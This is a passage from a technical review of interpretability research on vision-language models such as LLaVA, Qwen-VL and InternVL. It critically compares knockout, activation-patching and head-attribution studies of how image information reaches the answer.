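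In LLaVA-1.5-7B, vision-only information was highest at layers 0 and 1 and then declined. Language-only information rose slightly, dipped around layer 13 and then climbed steeply from about layer 19, reaching about 82 per cent of the total at the last layer. Wu and colleagues call this "modal transduction", a translation of visual evidence into language representations. They divide it into an injection stage (layers 0 to 10), a consolidation stage (10 to 20) and a decision stage (20 to 32). LLaVA-1.6-7B had nearly the same curves, with an average correlation of 0.96.

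These curves measure decodability. To test the explanation behind them, Wu and colleagues blocked the question tokens of LLaVA-1.6-7B from reading the image in all 32 layers at once. They predicted that vision-only information would rise because it could no longer leave the image positions, that joint information would rise because the model would have to fall back on less efficient processing, and that the total would rise as well. The last-layer changes were:

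| Type | Vision-only | Joint | Total | Language-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a relation | +18.1% | +25.9% | +8.6% | +7.7% |
| Logic about objects | +7.7% | +9.8% | +4.1% | +3.8% |
| Query a position | 0% | +25.2% | +10.0% | +9.5% |
| Compare attributes | −86.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −0.4% |
| Choose an attribute | +6.0% | −5.0% | −2.1% | −3.3% |
| Choose a category | +4.5% | −3.9% | −0.9% | −2.7% |

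All three predictions held for only two of the six types. Wu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to differences between the tasks. Questions about attributes and categories, for instance, have more shared information, which the researchers think gives the model other ways to reach the answer.

The last column is a bigger problem for their account. With the knockout in place, the question tokens could receive almost nothing from the image. Yet the late climb in language-only information stayed within 10 per cent of its normal value and rose in three types. It should have collapsed if it consisted mainly of translated visual evidence. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to compensation by the late layers, but those layers had almost no visual information at the question positions to compensate with. The measure apparently mostly captures something else, such as how well the wording of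 a question predicts the answer.

The estimates are also weak because the last step of the calculation uses only correlations between pairs of variables. In the example of the dog and the cat, the answer correlates with neither the photograph nor the question, so this step would find no joint information even though all of the information is joint. The low joint values are therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't combine image and question. The abstract puts the joint share below 2 per cent, but the last-layer figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B give an average of 1.28 joint bits out of 22.28, or 5.7 per cent, and a share above 2 per cent in all six types.

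The totals are also surprisingly large. Picking out one of 1,000 answers takes about 10 bits, less than half the reported average. In an appendix, the target is the correct answer's score, which is continuous and so doesn't have that limit, but Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values. They also acknowledge that a knockout across all layers cannot test the boundaries between their stages.

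### When information is decodable but the answer doesn't need it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for stages in LLaVA-1.5-7B while it wrote captions for 2,000 photographs. When the model named an object that was really in the photograph, the share of attention it gave to the image tokens stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26. They then used the logit lens to find the words closest to each image token. These words had little to do with the corresponding image patches in layers 5 to 18 but matched them in layers 19 to 26. They called layers 5 to 18 "visual information enrichment", in which the text position gathers visual information, and layers 19 to 26 "semantic refinement", in which the model interprets it.

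Attention weights and readable words don't establish necessity, but Jiang and colleagues also intervened by raising the attention scores on image tokens, most where many heads already had high scores. They then counted how many of 500 captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph.

| Layers with raised attention | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| None | 53.0% |
| 0–4 | 31.0% |
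| 5–18 | 25.0% |
| 19–26 | 53.4% |
| 27–31 | 53.4% |

The intervention worked best in the fourteen layers of the enrichment range (layers 5 to 18), where its effect was 28 percentage points. But the effect was still 22 points in the five layers before them, which Jiang and colleagues had left out of both stages. The result supports a difference between the first 19 layers and the rest, but gives little reason to place a boundary at layer 5.

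Raising attention in layers 19 to 26 didn't help, although the image tokens there are the easiest to read as words. The model could still be using these tokens, since it might already extract all the information it needs from them. But Zhang and colleagues removed all image tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B, and it answered questions just as accurately, with about 40 per cent less inference time. In a 32-layer model, the equivalent layers would be 16 to 31, which include the whole refinement range. For short answers, the image tokens seem to become readable as words only after the answer has stopped depending on them. Captions could be different, because the model has to keep drawing on the image to describe new objects.

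A probing study offers an even clearer case of information that the answer doesn't require. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, showed LLaVA-1.5-7B photographs of dogs and asked whether the image showed an animal. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the breed from the final token's stream. They then changed the question and tested the same classifiers again:

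- When "show" became "feature", accuracy dropped by about 40 per cent at layer 13 but recovered in deeper layers.
- When "animal" became "plane", so that the correct answer was no, accuracy fell and stayed low.
- When the model had to reply "1 or 0" in place of "yes or no", accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then declined.

From these patterns, Yu and Lee inferred four stages: visual grounding (layers 1 to 4), lexical integration (5 to 11), semantic reasoning (12 to 15) and answer formatting (16 onwards). They found the same order in Qwen2-VL, but at different depths. However, the model can identify a dog as an animal without distinguishing a beagle from a poodle. A drop in accuracy also doesn't mean that the breed has disappeared from the stream, because the changed question may only have moved it to a direction on which the classifier wasn't trained. The experiment shows at what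 depths different changes to the prompt alter the final token's stream, but not what those layers contribute to the answer.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, describe a different sequence, "attribute recognition" followed by "semantic disambiguation", which occurs in the vision encoder before the image reaches the backbone. They stopped the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B after each layer in turn, sent the unfinished patch vectors through the connector and applied the logit lens at layer 25 of the backbone. On 50 GQA images, words for attributes such as "fur" or "yellow" became more common from encoder layer 5 and peaked around layer 15, then declined as names such as "bear" replaced them.

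This is also evidence of decodability. The connector was trained on vectors from near the end of the encoder, so early layers may yield poor words partly because their vectors are in a form it didn't learn to process. Li and colleagues reply that the residual stream carries every earlier layer's output to the end, so the connector's training input already included that output. They concede that training a separate connector for each layer would be a more rigorous test. Even if that test found stages in the encoder, they would not imply stages in the backbone's heads.

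### Boundaries, averages and dependence

Three of these studies divided the backbone of the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and arrived at different boundaries:

| Study | Layer ranges | What sets the boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Lee | 1–4, 5–11, 12–15, 16 onwards | Breed classifiers at the final token |
| Jiang and colleagues | 5–18, 19–26 | Attention to the image and readable image tokens |
| Wu and colleagues | 0–10, 10–20, 20–32 | Information in averaged image and question streams |

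Layer 13 belongs to a stage called "semantic reasoning", "enrichment" or "consolidation", depending on the study. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since the researchers measured different things at different positions. But a boundary found with one method is not a general property of the model. Even with one method, the boundary may vary. In *From Redundancy to Relevance*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025) tracked information flow with attention scores and gradients and found that the layer where the flow drops off varies with the context.

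Knocking out a window of layers together blurs the boundaries further. Suppose that only layers 2 and 10 move image information to the question. A nine-layer window covers layer 2 when its centre is at layers 0 to 6, and layer 10 when its centre is at layers 6 to 14. The curve would then be low from layer 0 to layer 14, even though only two layers move the information. A five-layer window would produce two separate low stretches, at layers 0 to 4 and 8 to 12.

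Zhang, Yadav and colleagues tested whether wide windows created the two drops by varying the window from 1 to 15 layers on attribute questions. The drops appeared in the same order at the different widths and gradually merged as the windows grew, so wide windows did not create them. Wide windows do make the layer numbers imprecise. A drop at layer 4 comes from blocking layers 0 to 8, so it doesn't mean that the first transfer ends at layer 4.

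A stronger objection is that the curve averages over many questions. If some questions need the image only at layer 2 and the others only at layer 10, the average shows two drops even though no single question involves two transfers. The reported drops of about 60 and 21 per cent add up to less than 100, so they could come from different questions. This is less likely because both drops occur at similar depths in each of the six question types, but a single type could still contain a mixture. Averaging could also hide stages, since sharp stages at a different depth for each question would produce a smooth curve. Counting how many individual questions show both drops would help to settle this.

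It is also unclear whether the object-specific transfer depends on the general one. At the reported averages, an answer with a probability of 0.80 would fall to 0.32 if the early, general transfer were blocked, and to 0.63 if the later, object-specific one were blocked. If the later transfer is useless without the early one, blocking both should still leave 0.32. If blocking each transfer lowers the probability by the same proportion whether or not the other is blocked, blocking both should leave 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.79 = 0.25. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues blocked only one window at a time, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

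They did find a more general dependence. They compared the most likely words at the question positions after the last layer, with and without the knockout. Blocking access to the image in the lower layers changed these words considerably, so what the question positions contain in late layers depends on the information they receive early on.

There is also good evidence that the transfer of image information to the final token depends on an earlier transfer to other text tokens. In these LLaVA models, the final token takes little directly from the image, so most of the image information it receives must first have entered other text positions. For short questions, it is therefore well supported that the stages occur in order. Image information moves into the question tokens in the lower layers and then to the final token around the middle, and the model can do without the image tokens in the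 upper half. The division of the first transfer into a general and an object-specific stage is clearest in LLaVA-1.5-13B and is better understood as a change in which image patches matter most.

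## Whether the answer reads the image directly or through the question

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues concluded from their knockouts on LLaVA models that the question tokens carry the image information to the answer. Two other studies from the same year also used attention knockout but reached different conclusions. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found signs of a direct route from the image tokens to the answer in LLaVA-1.5. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found that text tokens hold a general summary of the image, while the model takes finer details directly from the image tokens.

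### Two early knockout experiments

Neo and colleagues wrote 100 questions about photographs, such as "What is on the bed?" They began the model's reply with "It is a" and checked the next token. In a first experiment, they replaced some of the image tokens with an average token before the image entered the backbone. Replacing the tokens that covered the object, along with the tokens immediately around them, made 87 per cent of the correct answers wrong. Replacing 40 random tokens made none wrong, so the information about an object is mostly in and around the patches that show it.

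In a second experiment, Neo and colleagues left the image tokens intact and only blocked the final token from attending to them. Blocking attention to the object's tokens and their neighbours in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82 per cent of its normal level, and doing so in all layers reduced it to 67 per cent. They inferred from this that the final token reads the object directly in the middle-to-late layers.

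The two experiments suggest that direct attention from the final token to the object tokens accounts for less than half of the correct answers that depend on the object. When the object tokens are replaced, no position can receive information about the object, and the model keeps only 13 per cent of its correct answers. When only the final token is blocked from attending to the object tokens, the model keeps 67 per cent. The difference of 54 points must come from information that reached the final token through other positions. These could be question tokens, template tokens, the words "It is" or other image tokens. Neo and colleagues ruled out one candidate, the last row of image tokens, where Basu and colleagues had suggested that the model stores a summary. They didn't block the question tokens from attending to the image, so their results don't show how much the question contributes.

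Kaduri and colleagues gave InternVL2-76B and LLaVA-1.5-7B a more open task. They showed the models 80 photographs with the prompt "describe the image", and the models wrote a paragraph about each. GPT-4 listed the objects in the descriptions written with and without a knockout. The researchers then compared the two lists using an F1 score, which is high only if the description written with the knockout keeps the original objects and adds few others. Human raters agreed with GPT-4's judgements about 96 per cent of the time. A knockout that changed almost nothing still scored only about 0.8, because GPT-4 was inconsistent about what to list as an object.

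When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image, InternVL2 scored 0.4. It still described a black cat in a sink but no longer mentioned the tap or the toothpaste. Allowing access to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.81. This is good evidence that generated tokens read details directly from the image in the middle layers.

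When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the prompt's text tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to zero. InternVL2's replies were apologies, repeated over and over in one case, or statements that it could not see images. They took this to show that the question tokens hold an essential summary. But they divided the sequence into image, query and generated tokens, so their "query tokens" include the template tokens and the final prompt token. The knockout therefore also prevented the first word of the reply from drawing directly on the image. Once the reply had begun with an apology, later tokens may have continued it, although they could still attend to the image. The score of 0.4 has the reverse problem, because in that experiment the final prompt token could still read the image directly.

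### Giving the two routes different information

Knockout shows whether a model can answer without a route. To find out which route it uses when both are open, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, turned to activation patching between pairs of images. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the central experiments on InternVL3.5-4B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and two larger Qwen3-VL models. The two images in a pair have the same question but different answers:

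| Task | Example question | Synthetic pair | Natural pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | What is the shape of the object in the image? | Another shape with the same colour and position | Two photographs of different objects |
| Relations | Where is the star in relation to the circle? | The star moves to another side of the circle | A photograph and its mirror image |
| Localization | Where is the star in the image? | The only shape moves to another side | A photograph and its mirror image |

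The synthetic images show coloured shapes on a white background, with 400 images per task. The natural recognition questions come from Neo and colleagues, and most ask what a person is holding. The other photographs come from five existing collections. Since a mirror image swaps only left and right, the natural pairs for relations and localization use only questions whose answer is "left" or "right". Salazar and colleagues used only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both images. In their main setting, the prompt ends with "Answer with a single word".

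They did not patch single heads. They replaced the entire residual stream at all image tokens, at all question tokens or at the final token, either in one layer or in every layer. Let $x$ be the original image, $\tilde x$ the other image in the pair and $\tilde y$ the correct answer for $\tilde x$. The restoration score is the share of the difference in the probability of $\tilde y$ that the patch closes:

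$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde y) - P_x(\tilde y)}{P_{\tilde x}(\tilde y) - P_x(\tilde y)}$$

Suppose the original image shows a star and the other a circle. The model gives "circle" a probability of 0.02 for the star image and 0.92 for the circle image. If patching the question tokens from the circle run into the star run raises the probability of "circle" from 0.02 to 0.47, the score is (0.47 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.5. Salazar and colleagues set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. The score has the same form as the mediation fraction, but it uses probability instead of loss and covers a group of positions instead of a head.

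Patching the image tokens in an early layer should score close to 1 on either route, because all the text tokens read the image after that point. The routes differ in deeper layers. On the text-mediated route, patching the image tokens stops affecting the answer once the question tokens have read them, and patching the question tokens starts to affect it. On the direct route, patching the image tokens keeps affecting the answer until the final token has read them, and patching the question tokens never affects it.

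Patching the question tokens in every layer gives them the activations they would have had if the image showed a circle, while the image tokens still represent a star. The final token is not patched, so the answer depends on which of the two sources influences it more.

### How the route changes with the task

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the conflict had these results:

| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer follows the image tokens | Answer follows the question tokens |
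|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Recognition | Natural | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Relations | Synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Relations | Natural | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localization | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Localization | Natural | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Patching one layer at a time showed the same pattern. In recognition, patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer. In relations, the scores shifted from the image tokens to the question tokens in the middle of the network, and then to the final token.

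The switch in localization is harder to explain, since the question has the same form for both kinds of image. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a photograph contains other objects, so the model must first find the one in the question. A synthetic image contains only one shape, so the model can report its position without matching the word "star" to anything. Adding more shapes to the synthetic images would test this explanation. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy of 100 per cent on the synthetic task comes from comparing only the four permitted answers. When it could choose any word, its top answer was "center" for 184 of the 400 images, although none had a shape there.

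Rewording the questions didn't change the dominant route in any task. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B used the same routes as the 4B model, although the 8B model followed the question tokens in only 79.5 per cent of the synthetic relations. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern in the layer-by-layer test, but with lower scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed in using the text-mediated route for localization on synthetic images too.

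Studies of other tasks are broadly consistent with a difference between naming a property and combining several pieces of information. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports patching between photographs of objects in normal and unusual colours, such as a yellow and a blue banana. In nine models, patching only the text tokens changed at most 2 per cent of the answers. Patching only the image tokens reproduced between 70 per cent (Qwen2-VL) and about 100 per cent (the LLaVA models) of the effect of patching everything. The text result is more informative because an image patch can also affect the answer through the text tokens, if they read the patched image in later layers.

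*Getting to the Point* (2026) reports that, in counting tasks, patching the image tokens in earlier layers changed the predicted number. Patching them in later layers did not, because the answer then depended on information already in the text tokens. This result is consistent with the final token getting the number through the question tokens, but the final token could also have read it directly from the image in an earlier layer. Only a separate patch at the question tokens can distinguish these two explanations.

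Salazar and colleagues explain a disagreement about spatial reasoning in the same way. Kang and colleagues asked how two objects were placed relative to each other and found a text-mediated route, while Cui and colleagues asked for an object's colour and found a direct one.

### Answer choices move recognition towards the text

Listing the possible answers in the prompt can change the route that image information takes in a recognition question. Salazar and colleagues replaced "Answer with a single word" with an instruction to choose from a list of words, such as "circle", "square", "star" or "triangle". Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy barely changed, but patching the question tokens in the middle layers now often changed the answer to the other image's shape. The same shift appeared with photographs. For questions about relations and localization, the dominant route was the same under both formats.

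A likely reason is that the list gives the model text positions where it can compare each answer with the image. The token for "star" comes after the image and can attend to it, so its stream can record whether the image shows a star. The model can then pick the best-matching word at the final token. Without the list, no word in the question names the answer, and "shape" or "object" is a less obvious place to store it. The patching results don't establish this mechanism, because Salazar and colleagues patched all question tokens together rather than testing the listed words separately.

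An experiment on video did separate them. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, showed two 7B models short videos with two descriptions in Italian, one of which was wrong in a single detail. For example, a girl was upset because of a cockroach or because of a loud noise. They blocked different parts of the text from attending to the video in all layers, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points. On questions about causes, the results were:

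| Text blocked from attending to the video | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to choose | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| Description A | −7.87 | −8.75 |
| Description B | −4.87 | −8.50 |
| The instruction and both descriptions | −15.50 | −12.56 |
| The reply | +0.25 | +0.19 |

Qwen2.5-VL answered 81 per cent of these questions correctly with the video and 62 per cent without it, so blocking the instruction and both descriptions removed most of what the video contributed. The reply's own access to the video could not make up for this. Results were similar for questions about spatial relations but less clear for those about the order of events, on which both models scored below chance under this scoring method. Within the descriptions, blocking the nouns generally had one of the largest effects, which would make sense if the model checks the objects in each description against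 the video.

In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) also found that information reached the answer through the question. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes both video and sound, on multiple-choice questions with four options. Information moved from the video and sound into the question in the middle layers, then to the final token in the late layers. They found no direct flow from the video or sound to the final token, although its attention to the video rose sharply at layer 31. Masking video and sound from that layer onwards left accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. They counted the options as part of the question, so the result may not apply to open-ended questions.

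The effect of answer choices also helps explain why Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found the text-mediated route so consistently. Their six question types either named possible answers ("wood or metal"), compared or combined objects, or asked for a position in a photograph. In Salazar and colleagues' experiments, prompts of these kinds mostly led to the text-mediated route. None of the six was an open question about what an object is, the kind Neo and colleagues asked.

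### Why the answer survives when its route is blocked

Salazar and colleagues then applied knockout to the same tasks. They blocked one connection at a time in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B and recorded the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Task | Images | Final token from image | Question from image | Final token from question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
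| Recognition | Natural | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | Synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations | Natural | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Natural | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

In the patching experiment, the answer followed the image tokens in at least 96 per cent of recognition pairs, although the direct route would seem irrelevant to recognition from the numbers above alone.

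The two results are compatible if the image tokens and the question tokens both encode the star and the model can answer from either copy. Knockout leaves the copy in the question tokens intact, so it shows only that the model can answer without reading the image tokens directly. Paired patching leaves both routes open but makes the copies disagree, so the answer shows which copy the model uses.

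To check that the question tokens hold a usable copy, Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise and patched in the question tokens' streams, in all layers, from a run with the real image. The model named the correct shape for every synthetic image and the correct object for 82 per cent of photographs. Accuracy on photographs rose to 92 per cent when a plain black or white image replaced the noise. It reached 99 per cent, even with noise, when the prompt listed possible answers, as expected if the listed words collect information about the object.

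The patched streams came from ordinary runs in which the final token could also read the image directly. The question tokens therefore hold information about the object even when nothing is blocked. Under the knockout, the final token comes to rely on this existing copy, so no new transfer from the image to the question is needed.

Salazar and colleagues describe this as rerouting to a fallback, which makes up for the loss more fully than the backup heads in text models do.

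It is less certain that the fallback is idle in a normal run. Suppose the direct route always adds 10 to the logit of the shape it carries, and the text-mediated route always adds 5. In a normal run with a star, both add to "star", which leads "circle" by 15. The three situations then look like this:

| Situation | Logit for "star" | Logit for "circle" | Probability of "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|
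| Normal run | 15 | 0 | almost 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 5 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Question tokens patched from a circle run | 10 | 5 | 0.007 |

The answer is "star" each time. Blocking the direct route does no visible harm, and patching the question tokens gives a restoration score of only 0.007. But the model doesn't reroute information in this example, and the question tokens supply a third of the total evidence throughout. "Star" leads the other answers by so much that this contribution barely affects its probability after the softmax. The patching results therefore don't establish that recognition relies entirely on the direct route. They show that the answer follows the image tokens when the image and question tokens carry conflicting information. Measuring the change in logits instead of probabilities would better show whether the question tokens normally contribute.

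### Blocking the question in LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5-7B fits this account less neatly. Blocking its question tokens from attending to the image reduced its accuracy at naming synthetic shapes from 100 to 24.5 per cent, which is what it scored without any image. Blocking the final token from attending to the image reduced accuracy by only 0.5 points. Its layer-by-layer patching results had also pointed to a direct route for recognition, in which case blocking the question tokens should have made little difference, as in Qwen3-VL-4B.

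This is probably because paired patching misses what both images have in common. Two coloured shapes on a white background give the question tokens much the same general information, so patching those tokens exchanges only the identity of the shape. LLaVA-1.5's final token may read that identity directly from the image, but only if the question tokens have already received some image information, perhaps because it helps form a suitable query. A knockout removes this general information too. One could test this by repeating the knockout and patching in question-token streams from a run with a different shape. If the model again named the shape in the original image, its direct route would depend on the question tokens having read an image, but not on which shape that image showed.

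If so, the routes a model needs can differ from the routes it uses. Qwen3-VL-4B can still produce the answer without the direct route, even though it uses that route under paired patching. LLaVA-1.5 needs the connection from the image to the question, even though patching detects no shape information passing through it.

### Template tokens, longer answers and heads

In the Qwen3-VL-4B knockouts, relations depended heavily on the question tokens attending to the image, but blocking the final token from attending to the question tokens lowered performance by at most 1.5 points. The text-mediated route should need both steps. Salazar and colleagues excluded the template tokens from every group they patched or blocked, so the information may pass from the question tokens through the template tokens to the final token. It could also switch to the direct route when the second step is blocked.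 They did not settle whether either happens. In LLaVA-1.5, blocking the same step had much larger effects, including a 38.2-point drop on one set of relations.

Each answer in these experiments also depends on a single predicted token. As a partial check, Salazar and colleagues began the reply with "The star is located at the" or a similar phrase and patched those words together with the question, but the dominant routes didn't change. A long description is different because the model can read the image again at each new word. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 in Kaduri and colleagues' experiment suggests that it does so for details.

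Replacing whole residual streams also does not show which heads move the information. If patching the question tokens at layer 15 changes the answer, heads in earlier layers must have brought image information to those tokens, and heads in later layers must pass it on.

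## Whether a few heads or many carry the image

To find out which heads carry image information, Kim and colleagues studied how ten models name the main object in a photograph. The models came from four families: LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT (7B and 13B each), InternVL2.5 (1B, 2B, 4B and 8B) and Qwen2-VL (2B and 7B). The 200 photographs, each with one main object, came from COCO, a large collection of images with labelled objects.

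To ablate a head, the researchers replaced the keys and values it reads from the image tokens with averages over 100 COCO photographs. The head can still attend to the image and read the text, but the image vectors it reads no longer depend on the photograph. They then measured the answer's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, scaled so that the intact model scores 1.

Ablating one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B had little effect. In 80 per cent of cases, no head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the logit change. This may mean that many heads each contribute a little, but it could also happen if several heads carried the same information or if other heads compensated for the ablated one.

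### Head attribution

To separate the heads' contributions, Kim and colleagues ablated many at once. They adapted a method from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, which predicts how a model's output changes when an experimenter ablates random subsets of its components. For each photograph, head attribution works as follows:

1. Choose 75 per cent of the heads at random (768 of the 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B) and ablate them together.
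2. Run the model and record the scaled logit of the answer.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with new random choices.
4. Fit a linear regression to 8,000 of the runs and test it on the other 2,000.

The regression has one coefficient $\theta_n$ per head:

$$\hat\pi(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The coefficient estimates how much the logit rises when the head is intact, averaged over many random sets of other intact heads. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method takes about 0.8 hours on a GPU per photograph, or roughly 160 hours for all 200.

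Suppose a model has only three heads. A and B carry the same information, and either one is enough to raise the score by 0.9. C adds 0.1. A regression over all eight combinations gives these estimates:

| Intact heads | Score | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| A, or B | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| A and C, or B and C | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| All three | 1.0 | 1.23 |

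Ablating A or B alone in the full model doesn't change the score, while ablating C alone lowers it by 0.1, so ablating single heads would rank C first. The regression instead compares the average score with A (0.95) and without it (0.50), which gives A a coefficient of 0.45. B also gets 0.45, and C gets 0.10.

These coefficients depend on how many heads are ablated in a typical run. A matters only when B is ablated, so its coefficient is 0.9 times the share of runs in which B is ablated. If each head has a 75 per cent chance of ablation, A's coefficient is 0.68, but if the chance is 12.5 per cent, it falls to 0.11, barely more than C's.

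Kim and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they varied the share of ablated heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent. Regressions with more than half the heads ablated found smaller sets of heads that preserved the answer. This suggests that heads can substitute for one another. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the difference, because in a purely additive model the two extremes would be equally informative. The finding also supports the choice to ablate 75 per cent of heads, far more than the 5 or 10 per cent that Shah and colleagues ablated in image classifiers.

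On the held-out runs, the regression explained between 77 per cent (InternVL2.5-8B) and 92 per cent (InternVL2.5-1B) of the variation in the logit, with 82 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. This is a good fit for a regression that leaves out interactions between heads, but it was measured on runs in which most heads are missing. In the three-head example, the regression explains 67 per cent of the variation but predicts a score of 1.23 for the intact model, whose true score is 1. A high R-squared therefore doesn't show that the heads act independently in a normal run.

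### Faithfulness and completeness

Kim and colleagues used two tests to check whether the regression had found the right heads. Faithfulness is the score when only the chosen heads are intact, so it shows whether they suffice. Completeness is the score when only the chosen heads are ablated. A low value is better because little of the answer is then left without those heads. For each photograph, the researchers counted how many heads they needed to get faithfulness above 0.8 and how many to get completeness below 0.2.

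Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, so the heads outside a faithful set can evidently produce much of the answer themselves. If the heads' effects added up, the two counts would be about the same, since a set that supplies 0.8 of the score would leave 0.2 for the rest. In the example, A alone has a faithfulness of 0.9, but ablating it leaves the score at 1.0 because B still works. The score falls below 0.2 only after both are ablated.

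*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives this asymmetry for OR gates. For AND gates, the requirements are reversed, so a faithful set must include both components, but removing either one destroys the effect. The larger count for completeness suggests that the heads that read the image are more often redundant than mutually dependent.

The researchers compared head attribution with choosing heads at random, by their attention to the image, and by the effect of ablating each head alone. Head attribution needed fewer heads than these baselines on both the faithfulness and completeness tests, and this held in LLaVA-1.5-7B with stricter and looser thresholds. The faithfulness test suits head attribution because its regression was fitted to runs with most heads ablated. The completeness test leaves most heads intact, so head attribution's advantage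 there is more convincing.

Larger models had more redundant heads, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the models' greater complexity. The regression also fitted the largest model in each family worse than the smallest, as expected if redundancy increases with size. But larger models have more coefficients to estimate from the same 10,000 runs, which could also weaken the fit.

### Redundancy and self-repair

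Completeness depends only on the final score, so it cannot distinguish redundant heads, which always supply copies of the same information, from backup heads, which contribute more after other heads fail.

Researchers have studied the difference most closely in text models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines a known backup head in GPT-2 small as the model names the recipient in a sentence. The head normally adds 0.07 to the correct name's lead over the other name, but it adds 0.21 when the main heads for this task are removed. It already attends to the correct name in the intact model, so it seems to do more of what it was already doing weakly.

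Some apparent repair may have another cause. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that certain heads act as counterweights, which lower the answer's logit in proportion to how much other heads raise it. Suppose a main head adds 10 to the logit and a counterweight subtracts 3. Ablating the main head also stops the counterweight, so the logit falls by 7 instead of 10. The smaller drop looks like compensation by another head, even though no head has taken over the main head's role. On the same naming task, the seven heads that followed the paper's proportional rule were all counterweights.

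According to the same paper, Rushing and Nanda found that part of self-repair comes from rescaling the residual stream. Removing a large contribution reduces the stream's norm, and the rescaling step then enlarges the remaining contributions.

One would have to record the other heads' outputs before and after an ablation to find out which of these occurs in vision-language models. Kim and colleagues' tests show that other heads can support the answer, but not whether those heads already did so in the normal run.

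### Similar objects use similar heads

The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some mattered for most photographs and others for only a few. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, head 29 in layer 14 was among the five most important heads for photographs of a dog, a boat and a doughnut. The logit lens, applied to this head's output, gave "Nature" and "Safari" for the dog, "fish" and "boat" for the boat, and "chef" for the doughnut. Head 9 in layer 17 was in the top five only for the boat, where the logit lens gave words such as "boat", "floating" and "dock".

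Kim and colleagues then compared the full sets of coefficients. Photographs of the same object tended to have similar coefficients even when the object's size and position differed, and photographs of related objects, such as two kinds of animal, often did too. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found similar patterns across 300 photographs, sketches and clip-art images. They concluded that the image's meaning, rather than its visual appearance, determines which heads the model uses.

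Alternatively, the answer word may determine the grouping. The regression predicts the logit of the correct word, so heads that write in the direction of "dog" get high coefficients for both a photograph and a sketch of a dog. Asking for the broader category, so that the answer becomes "animal", would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the coefficients stayed much the same, they would reflect the content of the image more than the word the model has to produce.

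The coefficients also changed little when the researchers reworded the question. Across nine other prompts, such as "In one word, what is the primary focus of the photo?", their cosine similarity to the original coefficients ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, where 1 means the same relative pattern. All the prompts still asked for the main object, so this doesn't show that the coefficients are stable across tasks. Heads that matter for every photograph would also raise the similarity between any two sets of coefficients.

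### Template tokens receive the image

Next, Kim and colleagues asked which text tokens these heads write to. They kept only the smallest set of heads with a faithfulness above 0.8 and, for one text token at a time, replaced the real image information with the average. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the logit fell most when they did this to the final token, the colon. It also fell for parts of "ASSISTANT", but hardly changed for the question tokens.

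This test could miss information that several question tokens share, since each could make up for another. The researchers therefore also ran the reverse test, letting only three tokens receive the real image: the first and third pieces of "ASSISTANT" and the colon. These preserved 97.7 per cent of the logit. The template tokens and the final token preserved 89 to 95 per cent in the other LLaVA models, 82 to 94 per cent in InternVL2.5, 99 per cent in the 2B version of Qwen2-VL, and 82 per cent in the 7B version.

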